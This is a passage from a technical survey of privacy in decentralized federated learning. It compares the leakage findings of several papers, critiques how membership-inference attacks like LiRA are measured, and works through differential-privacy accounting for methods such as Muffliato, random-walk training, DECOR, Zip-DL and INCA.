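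Ji and colleagues average leakage over all pairs of attacker and victim, which determines the size of the advantage they find. They count a neighbour's gradient as fully exposed and a non-neighbour's as fully hidden, so average leakage is the server's leakage multiplied by the share of possible links that exist. On a ring of ten nodes, that share is 10 out of 45, or 22 percent. The calculation covers a single exchange, but the attack of El Mrini and colleagues shows that gradients of non-neighbours can leak over several rounds.

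The average also does not account for how many parties see each victim's gradient. A node with four neighbours exposes its gradient to four parties, rather than to a single server. If each party, including the server, independently has a 5 percent chance of being curious, the chance that at least one curious party sees the gradient is about 18.5 percent with four neighbours and 5 percent with a server.

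In *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) replace model averaging with two distributed optimization algorithms, ADMM and PDMM. Each node solves its own optimization problem, with terms that pull its model towards its neighbours' models, and exchanges auxiliary variables that coordinate the process. These variables start at random values, which nodes send once over encrypted links. After that, they send only the changes, unencrypted.

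An observer who reads all the unencrypted traffic and controls some of the nodes can then work out how each honest node's gradient changes between rounds, and the sum of the gradients over each connected group of honest nodes. The observer also learns each gradient masked by the random starting values, but this is useless when those values vary enough. The paper proves that together these reveal no more about a node's data than an observer learns in server-based training, where it sees every gradient.

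The advantage depends on the model. There is none for logistic regression, because the same division as before recovers a record from the changes in the gradient. For neural networks, Yu and colleagues found that gradient inversion and membership inference worked less well against decentralized training than against server-based training. Their main reconstruction tests used 50 nodes, usually with two images each.

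The gap narrowed as more nodes colluded and disappeared when only one honest node was left. Their formula implies that a node can lose the advantage sooner. On the ring of four nodes from earlier, if nodes 2 and 4 collude, they cut node 1 off from node 3. The sum over node 1's group is then just its own gradient, although half of the nodes are honest. A node's protection depends on how many honest nodes it can reach without passing through a colluding one.

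| Study | Nodes exchange | Server-based comparison | Effect of more links | Decentralized training leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Models | A participant who sees the average; also the server | Each model reveals less, but gradients are easier to recover | More than the participant sees; at most what the server sees |
| Ji and colleagues | Gradients | A server that sees every gradient | More leakage without secure aggregation | Less than the server sees, unless the graph is complete |
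| Yu and colleagues | Changes in auxiliary variables | An observer who sees every gradient | Less leakage if they connect honest nodes | No more than that observer sees; less for neural networks |

Yu and colleagues say that their work is difficult to compare directly with that of Pasquini and colleagues because the algorithms and attackers differ. Yu and colleagues' proof does not show that a node learns less than an ordinary participant in a server-based system. Their observer can work out every honest node's model in every round, which is what a loss test needs. A server is safer for hospitals that trust one operator to average their models and release nothing else. Without such an operator, decentralization can limit what any one party sees, but it lets more parties see something.

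### Reading a membership score

Much of this dispute comes from how researchers measure leakage. Ji and colleagues criticise Pasquini and colleagues for relying on one membership attack. In their own comparison of the two kinds of training, Ji and colleagues found that two such attacks gave inconsistent results. Tests of defences have the same problem.

The best-known strong attack is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without, then checks which group's scores on the record are closer to the target model's score. The attacker does this separately for each record because some records are easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on them. An "offline" version needs less computation because it uses only shadow models trained without the record.

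Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give results for a CIFAR-10 classifier that show why AUC can mislead:

| Attack | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 0.600 | 0.10% |
| Offline LiRA | 0.556 | 3.26% |
| Full LiRA | 0.765 | 10.27% |

The single-threshold attack has a higher AUC than offline LiRA. But when the attacker may wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, the single threshold does no better than chance, while offline LiRA finds more than 3 percent of the members. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is therefore a better measure than AUC of how many people an attacker can confidently expose.

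Even this figure is an average over everyone in the dataset. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk for each record separately. At a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, the membership-inference attack LiRA found about 4 percent of members overall, but it identified the most vulnerable record 99.9 percent of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. In a hospital's data, the most exposed record might belong to a patient with a rare condition.

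Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. On a dataset of 50,000 records, it raises the attacker's overall true-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so it passes the usual tests. Most researchers lack the computing power to train the thousands of models needed to measure the risk to individual records directly, so Aerni and colleagues recommend planting "canaries", artificial records designed to be as vulnerable as the most exposed real ones. With 500 mislabelled canaries, 64 models were enough to approximate the risk to the most vulnerable record.

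The attacker should also know the defence and adapt to it. One defence, HAMP, scrambles a model's confidence scores but keeps the ranking of its predicted labels. Standard LiRA found 2.1 percent of members, and an attack that used only the predicted labels found almost three times as many. Another defence, which trains the released model on synthetic images, looked the most private of the five by the usual test, but an adapted attack found 72.2 percent of its canaries. Across the five defences, the improved tests found from 2 to more than 50 times as much leakage as the usual ones. At similar accuracy, none of the five protected canaries as well as training with random noise, even though the noise was far too weak to give a meaningful differential privacy guarantee.

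By these standards, Pasquini and colleagues' tests are weak because they use one threshold for all records and report average accuracy. Their results are good evidence that a neighbour's model leaks more than a server's averaged model, but they provide little evidence about the risk to the most vulnerable records.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argue that LiRA's published results overstate the danger in practice. When they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with common techniques against overfitting, full LiRA's success at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate fell from 10.27 to 2.72 percent, and the classifier became slightly more accurate. Starting from a network already trained on other images cut LiRA's success to 0.52 percent. They also point out that most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, which is rarely realistic. An attack might find 10 percent of members and wrongly flag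 0.1 percent of non-members. If half of 100,000 people are members, it flags 5,000 members and 50 non-members, so 99 percent of the people it flags are members. If only 1,000 are members, it flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so only about half are.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, go further and conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They count an attack as a real threat only if it meets five conditions:

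- The training data could lead to the disclosure of something sensitive.
- The model does not overfit, which they define as an accuracy gap of at most 10 points between training and unseen data.
- The model is accurate enough for someone to deploy it.
- At least 95 percent of the attack's claims are right when one person in ten is a member.
- The attack costs a reasonable amount of computing.

Their test for overfitting is too lenient. The CIFAR-10 classifier in which LiRA identified 10.27 percent of members would pass it, because its accuracy gap was about 6 points. Its loss was 71 times higher on unseen data than on training data, and Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that this ratio tracks LiRA's success much better than the accuracy gap does.

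The realistic-conditions argument also assumes an attacker who can only query a finished model. In D-PSGD, a neighbour receives the full model in every round, before averaging weakens the traces of local data. The final model may generalize well even if the exchanged models did not, so a low attack score on the final model is weak evidence that a defence works against neighbours. A convincing test would place canaries in the victim's data and attack the exchanged models over many rounds, combining everything the attacker has received.

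## Independent noise on shared models and how its protection is counted

The attacks on training records work because nodes send their models exactly as training left them. The simplest defence is for each node to add random noise to its model before sending it. Differential privacy turns the amount of noise into a privacy guarantee, but the guarantee is hard to calculate because each node sees only some of the messages and the guarantee depends on which ones.

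### Clipping, then noise

Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, set out the usual private version of D-PSGD. In each round, a node does the following:

1. It computes the gradient on its data.
2. It clips the gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the node shrinks it to length C. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
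3. It adds a random number to every entry, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s.
4. It updates its model with the noisy gradient, sends the model to its neighbours and averages as usual.

Noise can hide only a change of limited size, and without clipping, a single unusual record could change the gradient by any amount. The sensitivity D is the largest change that the protected data can make. If gradients are clipped to length C, replacing one with another can change the result by up to 2C, because the two can point in opposite directions. A node that trains on a batch clips each record's gradient separately and then averages them, which makes D smaller.

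Suppose an attacker knows everything about a node except whether one record is in its data, and sees one noisy gradient. The two possibilities produce two bell curves of width s, with centres at most D apart. The ratio D/s, the signal-to-noise ratio, therefore limits how well any attack can do. Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, give the formula that converts a ratio μ into ε and δ:

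δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Here Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The same two curves give the best scores a membership attack can achieve.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Best possible AUC | Most members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.14% | 0.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.4% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.8% | 4.4 |
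| 5 | 0.9998 | 97% | 33 |

These are upper bounds for a record that changes the gradient by the full D. Most records change it by less, and most attackers know less than the worst-case attacker.

Each additional round gives the attacker another noisy model to observe. If the same record takes part in every round and the noise is fresh each time, the squared ratios add up, so T rounds multiply the ratio by √T. Noise that gives a ratio of 1 in one round gives 5 after 25 rounds. To keep the ratio at 1 over those 25 rounds, each node would need to add five times as much noise in every round.

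### Credit for averaging

Local differential privacy, the cautious approach, assumes that the attacker sees everything a node sends. It covers any group of colluding nodes, but it makes the average less accurate. If 100 nodes each add noise of size s, the average of their values has noise of size s/10. If one node's value can change by at most D, it can move the average by at most D/100, so a trusted server could average first and then add noise of only s/100. The ratio of maximum change to noise is D/s in both cases, but the squared error is 100 times larger without the server, or n times larger with n nodes.

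But most nodes do not see every message. *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) defines pairwise network differential privacy, which sets a separate bound for each ordered pair of nodes u and v on how much a change in u's data can alter the messages v receives. It measures privacy loss with Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes losses easy to add up across rounds. For Gaussian noise, the loss is α/2 times the squared signal-to-noise ratio, where the analyst chooses α > 1.

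Suppose five nodes each hold a value with noise of size s, and an observer sees only the average of the five. Changing one node's data moves the average by at most D/5. The noise in the average is s/√5, because independent errors partly cancel. The ratio is therefore

(D/5) ÷ (s/√5) = D/(s√5)

which is about 2.2 times smaller than the D/s that a direct neighbour faces. In the table, this is the difference between an ε of 4.4 and an ε of 1.8, with no extra noise.

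The gain shrinks if the observer also knows k of the other four noisy values, because it can subtract them, and the ratio rises to D/(s√(5 − k)). With all four, the observer recovers the fifth node's noisy value and learns as much as a direct neighbour. Colluding nodes can do the same by pooling their values. The gain also disappears if the observer sees the average in five rounds, with fresh noise each time, because the ratio returns to D/s.

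### Muffliato: add noise once, then average many times

In Muffliato, every node adds noise to its value and then averages with its neighbours several times before any node computes another gradient. The extra averaging requires more messages but no further noise, since it only recombines values that are already noisy. By the time a node's value reaches a distant observer, it has been mixed with noise from many other nodes.

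For a fixed graph, Cyffers, Even and colleagues give the loss from node u to node v as

loss(u→v) = (αD²/2s²) · Σ_t Σ_w [ (Wᵗ)²_wu / Σ_k (Wᵗ)²_wk ]

The sums run over the averaging steps t and the neighbours w of the observer v. The fraction is the squared weight of u's value in a message, divided by the sum of the squared weights of all the values in it. It equals 1 when a message contains only u's noisy value, and 1/5 when it mixes five values equally, as in the example.

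The formula adds up the messages as if the noise in each were independent, which can make the result too low. For example, in a line of three nodes where every link has a weight of one third, node 1 first receives node 2's noisy value and then the average of all three noisy values. The formula gives node 3 a fraction of 1/3. But node 1 can recover node 3's noisy value exactly by multiplying the average by three and subtracting its own noisy value and node 2's. The correct fraction is therefore 1, so node 3 has no more protection than a direct neighbour. It cannot have less, because everything node 1 sees comes from values that were noisy from the start.

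The theory also gives results for whole families of graphs, using the average privacy loss over all pairs of nodes. On expanders, which are sparse graphs that mix information quickly, Muffliato's error matches a trusted server's up to constant and logarithmic factors. On a ring, the error is no better than with local differential privacy, because averaging spreads information slowly. The basic version also gains nothing on a complete graph, because every node receives every other node's noisy value directly.

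Cyffers, Even and colleagues acknowledge that the average "does not correspond to a proper privacy guarantee". If a node has 10 neighbours among 1,000 nodes, and the privacy loss is 5 for each neighbour and zero for everyone else, the average is 0.05, which is not a useful measure of the ten neighbours' privacy.

In the paper's experiments, the privacy loss fell with distance on simulated graphs of 2,048 nodes. On graphs of Facebook friendships, it was much lower for people outside a user's own community, which suits a network where people trust their neighbours more than strangers. A logistic regression trained on housing data split among 2,000 or 4,000 nodes was about as accurate as one trained with a trusted server. Logistic regression is a small, convex problem, meaning that any local minimum of its error is also the global minimum, and the paper's theory of training assumes a strong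 form of convexity.

### One model on a random walk

*Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks* (Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay, 2024) analyses a different way of training, in which only one copy of the model exists. The node that holds it takes one noisy training step and passes the model to a randomly chosen neighbour, which does the same. An observing node sees the model only when the model reaches it, and by then other nodes may have changed the model and added their own noise.

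After T steps among n nodes, with noise of size s measured in units of the sensitivity, the loss from u to v is at most a constant times

(αT/(s²n)) · [ ln(T)/n − ln(I − W + J/n)_uv ]

Here W gives the probabilities of passing the model along each link, I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. The logarithm is that of a whole matrix, and it is easier to read as a sum:

−ln(I − W + J/n)_uv = Σ_i [ (Wⁱ)_uv − 1/n ] / i

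The entry (Wⁱ)_uv is the probability that the model is at v exactly i steps after it was at u. The sum measures how much more often than average the model reaches v soon after leaving u. Dividing by i gives later visits less weight because the model contains more noise by then. Network scientists call this kind of sum communicability.

On the four-node ring, the sum is about +0.07 for neighbours and −0.27 for opposite nodes. With 100 steps, the whole bracket is about 1.22 for neighbours and 0.88 for opposite nodes, so distance matters little on such a small graph. It matters much more on a star with one hub and 100 outer nodes, where, by the paper's formula, the privacy loss from an outer node's single step is about 100 times as large towards the hub as towards another outer node.

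In comparisons on graphs of 2,048 nodes, the random walk leaked less than Muffliato to nearby nodes and usually more to distant ones. With the random walk, protection against a direct neighbour can be stronger than the local guarantee because the model may visit other nodes first, whereas in Muffliato a neighbour always receives the noisy value.

The random walk also gave more accurate models. On a grid, logistic regression reached an accuracy of 0.80 with the random walk and 0.60 with Muffliato at an average loss of 0.5, and 0.92 and 0.72 at an average loss of 2. Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay attribute much of the gap to the number of training steps. If each node contributes ten times, Muffliato makes ten large steps in total, while the random walk makes ten small steps per node. However, only one node works at a time in the random walk, which is a drawback.

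These comparisons hold the average privacy loss equal, although the two methods distribute it differently over the pairs. The paper warns that separate privacy budgets for different pairs could create a "false sense of security". Its main formula assumes that a node does not know who passed it the model. If it does know, the protection is roughly that of a node one step closer. The credit for later noise relies on training steps never pushing two models further apart, which holds for suitable convex problems but not for neural networks in general.

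### Tighter accounts of the same noise

A privacy guarantee can improve without any change to the algorithm if the earlier calculation overstated the privacy loss. The nodes can then add less noise for the same ε. Three papers from 2025 aim for such gains.

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, recalculate the privacy loss of the random walk. Rényi differential privacy uses a few numbers to summarise how well an attacker can detect members, and converting these to ε and δ loses some precision. The paper instead keeps the whole error curve, which gives the lowest achievable share of missed members for every false-positive rate. It also uses the probability that the model first reaches an observer at a given step, whereas the earlier analysis used the probability that the model is there at that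 step, whether or not it has been there before.

On a 32-node hypercube, where every node has five neighbours, the new calculation gave a lower ε for nearly every pair of nodes. Accuracy improved most when privacy was strict and the graph was sparse. On an expander with ε = 5, a small neural network trained on MNIST reached 64.7 percent accuracy under the old calculation, 70.6 percent using exact first arrivals, and 79.2 percent when the whole curve was also kept. On a complete graph with ε = 10, accuracy rose only from 86.7 to 89.1 percent. In these experiments, Li, Su and colleagues focus on the privacy loss from one chosen node to another, so the stated ε need not hold for every pair on the expander.

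Bellet and colleagues provide a general method for algorithms in which nodes exchange noisy mixtures. They write everything the attacker observes as

O = AG + BZ

where G lists every gradient that every node computes, Z lists all the random noise, and A and B record how these enter the attacker's messages. For local differential privacy, the tables include every message. For a single curious node, they include only what it receives, and the columns for noise it already knows are zero. The same form also covers shared secrets, which the schemes for noise that cancels between nodes rely on.

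With independent noise, the squared signal-to-noise ratio, in units of D²/s², is at most the sum of the absolute values of the entries of B†B that belong to rounds using the target's data. Here B† is the pseudo-inverse of B. When an observer sees only the average of five values, every entry of B†B is 1/5, which reproduces the ratio D/(s√5). If the observer also sees the other four values, the target's entry becomes 1. For the line of three nodes, the method also gives the correct value of 1, which Muffliato's formula does not.

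Over long runs, however, Muffliato's formula usually overstates the loss, because it counts repeated information several times. Bellet and colleagues compared the two calculations on random graphs of 100 nodes, a Facebook graph of 148, a network of 271 PeerTube video servers and the 15 Florentine families. The new loss was up to 10 times lower for nodes one or two steps apart, and at least 100 times lower for nodes three or more steps apart. These Rényi losses grow with the square of the ratio, so a tenfold cut in the loss makes the ratio about 3.2 times smaller. Starting from a ratio of 1, that would lower ε from 4.4 to about 1.2.

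The same equation can help design the noise. In MAFALDA-SGD, an algorithm from the same paper, each node's noise depends on its own earlier noise, so that errors partly cancel over time. Nodes do not need to trust each other or share secrets, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker sees every message. On the housing data and the Facebook graph, its error was on average 31 percent lower than that of competing methods at the same ε, and it reached one chosen level of error with half the ε.

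### When a network can match a trusted server

With a trusted server, T rounds give a squared ratio of T/n, in units of D²/s². Koskela and Kulkarni work out when averaging between neighbours does equally well. They consider every way a node's contribution could vary over the rounds, such as a record pushing the model in the same direction each time, or first one way and then the other. A steady push always gives a squared ratio of about T/n in the long run, so averaging does equally well if no faster-changing pattern leaks more. Anyone who knows W can check this for each pair of nodes.

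On random graphs of 50 nodes, every sampled pair met the condition once the graph was well connected. Nodes that are close together on a ring fail it (up to eight steps apart on a ring of 50), so more noise is necessary. For pairs on slowly mixing graphs, Koskela and Kulkarni compute upper and lower limits on the true privacy loss that differ by only a few percent, which leaves little room for a better calculation in this setting. Their upper limits are also tighter than those of Bellet and colleagues.

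In a test with logistic regression on MNIST, 50 nodes matched a trusted server almost exactly at ε = 2, even on a sparse random graph, but the sparse graph fell short at ε = 0.3. The possible gain grows with the number of nodes, n. Matching a trusted server makes the signal-to-noise ratio √n times smaller than under the local guarantee, which is about 7 times for 50 nodes but only 3.2 times for ten hospitals.

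This result is weaker than it first appears because the observer in the analysis sees the model of only one node, such as its own. In plain D-PSGD, a curious node also receives each neighbour's model separately, before averaging. A direct neighbour therefore faces the full D/s in the first round, however well connected the graph is. The result is closer to describing a node that receives only sums.

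The other limit is that the proof may not cover training. It lets a node's update depend only on the node's data and on what the observer has already seen. In ordinary training, the gradient also depends on models that the observer has not seen, and Koskela and Kulkarni say that their guarantee excludes the training algorithm they analyse. Bellet and colleagues state their theorem without this restriction, which Koskela and Kulkarni add when they restate the theorem. If Koskela and Kulkarni are right, the low pairwise losses are proved for averaging but only estimated for training. The local guarantee does not have this problem, because its attacker sees every message.

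### A test on a larger network

The papers that provide these guarantees test them on logistic regression or small neural networks. Biswas and colleagues tested Muffliato on a ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.5 million parameters, to compare it with their own defence. They divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among 100 nodes and ran 10 averaging steps per training round, as the Muffliato paper recommends. They tried three noise levels and measured how well a loss-based membership attack worked.

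| Noise (standard deviation) | Training | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Better than without noise | Only slightly less successful |
| 0.05 | Broke down after about 45 rounds | Between the other two |
| 0.1 | Did not converge | Much less successful, on a model that had learned almost nothing |

Biswas and colleagues attribute the better training at the low noise level to the extra averaging, which also spreads useful information. At the middle level, the loss stopped being a valid number. On other tasks, high noise also nearly doubled a film recommendation model's error, from 1.10 without noise, and lowered a pretrained language model's accuracy in classifying tweets by 2.61 percentage points.

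The test favoured Muffliato by allowing ten times as much communication as ordinary training and changing the graph at every averaging step. Other conditions put it at a disadvantage. The uneven data helped the attacker and, as the paper notes, hurt Muffliato's training. The network was not convex, and 100 nodes are far fewer than the thousands in Muffliato's own experiments, where the benefit grew with the number of nodes.

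The more serious problem is that the noise levels have no stated ε. Biswas and colleagues searched for levels that gave high, medium and low attack success, and they write that the right level cannot be predicted. Differential privacy provides a way to calculate it, but only after clipping has fixed the sensitivity. If one record could move the update by a distance of 1, noise of 0.025 would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 in a single round, which is no meaningful protection. To bring the ratio down to 1, the record's influence would have to be limited to 0.025. The results therefore show the effect of noise tuned by trial and error, but not how accurate the model would be at ε = 5.

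Large models are harder to train with independent noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 on each of 11.5 million parameters has a total length of about 85, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a length of about 340. Only the noise along one direction hides a given record, but all of it disturbs the model. This agrees with Muffliato's theory, in which error grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Averaging over 100 nodes can shrink the length of the noise by at most a factor of 10. None of these papers trains a network of this size under a stated guarantee, so it remains unclear whether pairwise accounting lowers the required noise enough to make that practical.

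### Records, nodes and links

The meaning of an ε depends on what data it protects. Bellet and colleagues and Koskela and Kulkarni mainly protect a single record, the Muffliato and random-walk papers protect a node's entire data, and Li, Su and colleagues analyse both. If a node clips each gradient to length 1 and averages 100 of them, replacing one record moves the average by at most 0.02, while replacing all 100 can move it by 2. Protecting the whole node to the same degree then takes 100 times as much noise.

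A guarantee for single records lets a hospital tell a patient that an attacker can learn little about whether their scan was in the data. It does not stop the attacker from learning that the hospital treats unusually many patients with a certain infection, because that fact depends on hundreds of records. A guarantee for the whole node covers that fact too. If a node trains on a random batch in each round, any one record is usually absent, which further lowers the privacy loss for that record but not for the whole node.

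Neither version protects the links, because both compare two situations in which the data differ but the communication graph is the same. Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay assume that every node knows the graph and W, and observers need W to compute their own pairwise guarantees. Cyffers, Even and colleagues also consider random graphs in which nodes know only their own neighbours. The graph's secrecy then helps protect the data, but it is not itself guaranteed.

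Independent noise may make the links easier to find. The standard formula for inferring W can go wrong on ordinary model updates because they are rarely independent across nodes and over time, but independent Gaussian noise meets the formula's assumptions exactly. An observer who collects enough noisy models could, in principle, use the noise to trace how values spread from node to node. A small ε therefore does not establish that the noise hides links in practice, which needs separate tests against graph inference.

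## Correlated noise that cancels between nodes

Nodes can avoid much of the accuracy loss from independent noise by coordinating their noise so that it cancels. Suppose two nodes hold 5 and 7 and share a random number that nobody else knows, say 100. One node adds it and the other subtracts it, so they send 105 and −93. The messages still sum to 12, but an observer learns little from either one because the random number could just as easily have been 60 or −150.

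An exact sum can reveal a private value. An observer who knows that one node holds 5 can subtract it from the sum, 12, to get the other node's value, 7. Each node therefore also adds a little independent noise. If these amounts are +1 and −2, the messages become 106 and −95, and the sum is 11.

On a larger graph, each pair of linked nodes shares a random number with standard deviation c, and each node adds independent noise with standard deviation s. Rodio, Chen and Larsson (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise*, describe all the noise of one round with a table of covariances, which in this case is

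R = s²I + c²L

L is the graph Laplacian, which has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 in the entries for each pair of linked nodes. If s is zero, R has no inverse, because the sum of all the messages contains no noise. Otherwise, the squared signal-to-noise ratio for node i is D² times the i-th diagonal entry of R⁻¹, where D is again the sensitivity.

On the four-node ring, independent noise of D/2 gives a ratio of 2, or an ε of about 10 at δ = 0.00001. Adding cancelling noise ten times as large lowers the ratio to about 1 and ε to 4.4, without adding error to the sum. Independent noise alone would have to be twice as large to reach the same ε, so the reduction in independent noise is close to the factor of √n, here 2, that a trusted server gives.

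### Pairs of nodes with a shared seed

*The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training in an algorithm called DECOR. Before training, each pair of neighbours exchanges a random seed over an encrypted link. In each round, both neighbours use the seed to generate the same random numbers. A node clips its gradient, adds or subtracts the noise it shares with each neighbour, adds its own independent noise, then updates, sends and averages its model as usual.

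The shared noise usually takes several rounds to cancel. When node 1 on the ring averages its model with those of nodes 2 and 4, the noise it shares with them cancels, but the noise they share with node 3 remains and fades as the models keep mixing. Allouah and colleagues prove that, on suitable problems, the shared noise's contribution to the error after T rounds shrinks roughly as 1/T², while that of the independent noise shrinks as 1/T.

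Their attacker can read every message in the network but does not know the seeds that other nodes share. Against an outsider who knows no seeds, their bound amounts to

squared ratio ≤ D² · [ 1/(n s²) + (1 − 1/n)/(s² + a c²) ]

where a is the algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. It is n for a complete graph and zero for a graph in two separate pieces. With enough cancelling noise, the second term vanishes and the first is what a trusted server would give. Any connected graph can therefore reach that level, even a ring, where Muffliato gains nothing. However, a ring needs a lot of cancelling noise, because its connectivity is only about 0.15 with 16 nodes and 0.004 with 100.

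Allouah and colleagues tested DECOR with 16 nodes on a ring, a grid and a complete graph. For a small neural network on MNIST at the strictest privacy level, independent noise lowered accuracy by almost 10 points compared with a trusted server, while DECOR on a ring or grid lowered it by less than one. The tests covered only an outsider, not a curious node. Li, Su and colleagues have since extended their error-curve accounting to DECOR, which gives tighter privacy bounds for the same noise.

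DECOR correlates noise only between neighbours, so the outer nodes of a star cannot cancel each other's noise directly. Rodio and colleagues instead choose the whole table R to leave as little noise as possible after averaging. With 20 nodes, their method, CorN-DSGD, was more accurate than DECOR, especially on sparse graphs. But in the version they trained with, every node has the same seed and could calculate everyone else's noise. That version therefore protects only against outsiders. They describe a variant with separate seeds for groups of nodes but do not train with it.

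### Zip-DL: each node cancels its own noise

Zip-DL, the algorithm in *Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2024), cancels noise without shared seeds. For each model parameter, a node draws one random number for each neighbour and one for itself, then subtracts their average from each so that they add up to zero. It sends each neighbour a copy of its model with different noise added. If the mixing weights are unequal, it adjusts the numbers so that their weighted sum is zero.

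On the ring from the first example, node 1's model is 9 after local training. Suppose node 1 draws 5 for itself, −7 for node 2 and 8 for node 4. Subtracting their average, 2, gives noise of +3, −9 and +6. The table shows the result if only node 1 adds noise.

| Node | Copy of node 1's model | New model without noise | New model with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (kept) | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
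| 3 | None | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 8 |

The mean of the new models is 4.5 in both cases, but the noise spreads the models further apart, from 2 to 8 instead of 3 to 6. Later rounds of averaging shrink these differences, while each round adds new noise. Zip-DL adds no independent noise, so its noise never enters the network-wide average directly. It affects the average only by changing the models on which nodes compute their gradients, so it may do little to protect the final, fully averaged model from a membership attack.

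Biswas and colleagues prove a pairwise network differential privacy guarantee, but it has little practical use for long training runs. It assumes that the gradient of a noisy model follows a bell curve around the gradient of the noise-free model, which may not be true for a neural network. The bound also contains a factor that at least doubles every round and exceeds a million after 20 rounds. A separate guarantee that covers only averaging does not rely on this assumption or contain this factor.

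Biswas and colleagues compared Zip-DL with plain training and with Muffliato, which ran 10 averaging steps per training round. They used 128 nodes with six neighbours each, on a fixed graph and on one that changed every round. Each node had about 390 CIFAR-10 images, mostly from two classes, and trained a small image classifier with 89,834 parameters.

With noise a quarter the size of a typical gradient, Zip-DL cut the success of a linkability attack by 52 percentage points and lost 4 points of accuracy. Muffliato needed only an eighth as much noise for similar protection, but its accuracy was far more sensitive to noise. It sent 10.5 times as much data as Zip-DL to reach 50 percent accuracy, and at higher noise levels it never reached that accuracy. Zip-DL was also more accurate than Muffliato at the same success rate of a membership attack, although the paper reports that this attack "remains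 fairly robust to the noise". Both attacks used the loss of individual models. Neither combined models from different rounds or pooled the copies that several neighbours received, and Zip-DL's noise is most vulnerable to pooling.

### When neighbours collude

If all of a node's neighbours collude, they can average their copies of its Zip-DL model, and much of the noise cancels. In the example, nodes 2 and 4 hold 0 and 15, which average 7.5, close to the true 9. The remaining error comes from the +3 that node 1 kept. Biswas and colleagues include this share so that a surrounded node is still "protected to some extent". With six neighbours and equal weights, averaging reduces the noise to a sixth of its size in a single message. An eavesdropper who can read all six messages could do the same, which is why Rodio and colleagues call noise of this kind ineffective against outsiders. In Muffliato,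 every neighbour receives the same noisy value, so averaging the copies does not remove any noise.

The Zip-DL paper's guarantee for colluding nodes underestimates this danger. Its proof adds up the privacy losses of the messages, so six messages in one round would lose six times as much privacy as one. But noise a sixth as large makes the squared signal-to-noise ratio 36 times higher. The accounting of Bellet and colleagues is a safer way to calculate the loss because it covers Zip-DL and accounts for correlations between the noise in different messages.

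DECOR fails more sharply because a neighbour knows the noise it shares with the victim and can subtract it. On the ring, if only node 1 is curious, it can remove the noise on its own links, but nodes 2, 3 and 4 still share noise with each other, so the protection is close to that of a three-node network. If nodes 2 and 4 collude, they know all the noise that node 1 shares, and only node 1's independent noise still protects it. In a star, a single curious hub can do the same to any outer node.

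To protect against single curious nodes, the graph must therefore stay connected when any one node is removed. To protect against colluding groups, the honest nodes must stay connected when the whole group is removed. Designers can allow for collusion by adding more independent noise, but a node that a group could surround needs as much as it would without any cancellation. The risk is greater in large networks, because they use less independent noise. In a 100-node network tuned to a ratio of about 1, that noise is D/10, so a surrounded node would face a ratio of 10, enough for a nearly perfect membership attack.

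### When nodes drop out

The noise also fails to cancel if a node disconnects before sending its value. If the node holding 7 disconnects before it sends −93, the total includes the other node's 105 with all of its noise. The resulting error is largest when the cancelling noise is large, as it is when protecting a sparse graph.

The INCA protocol, from *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon, 2025), reduces this damage by adding each private value gradually. A node adds a small amount of independent noise to its value and splits the result into equal pieces. At each step, it adds one piece and some new noise to its running estimate and removes the noise from the step before. For example, if the result is 12, split into three pieces of 4, and the noise is +10 and then −6, the node adds 14, −12 and 10, which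 sum to 12. Between steps, the nodes average their estimates with others. If a node disconnects permanently, only the noise from its current step remains uncancelled, and that noise can be smaller because each step adds only part of the value.

The attacker is assumed to know who sent a message to whom at every step, and may control some nodes or read some messages. Privacy then depends on the messages the attacker does not see. These messages define a graph on the honest nodes, with an arrow from one node to another if the first sends the second an unseen message at any step. If every honest node can reach every other by following arrows, the independent noise can be almost as small as if a trusted server averaged the honest nodes' values. Dropouts raise the required amount somewhat. A node sends the same message to all its recipients in a step, so if the attacker controls even one of them,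 that step adds no arrows from that node.

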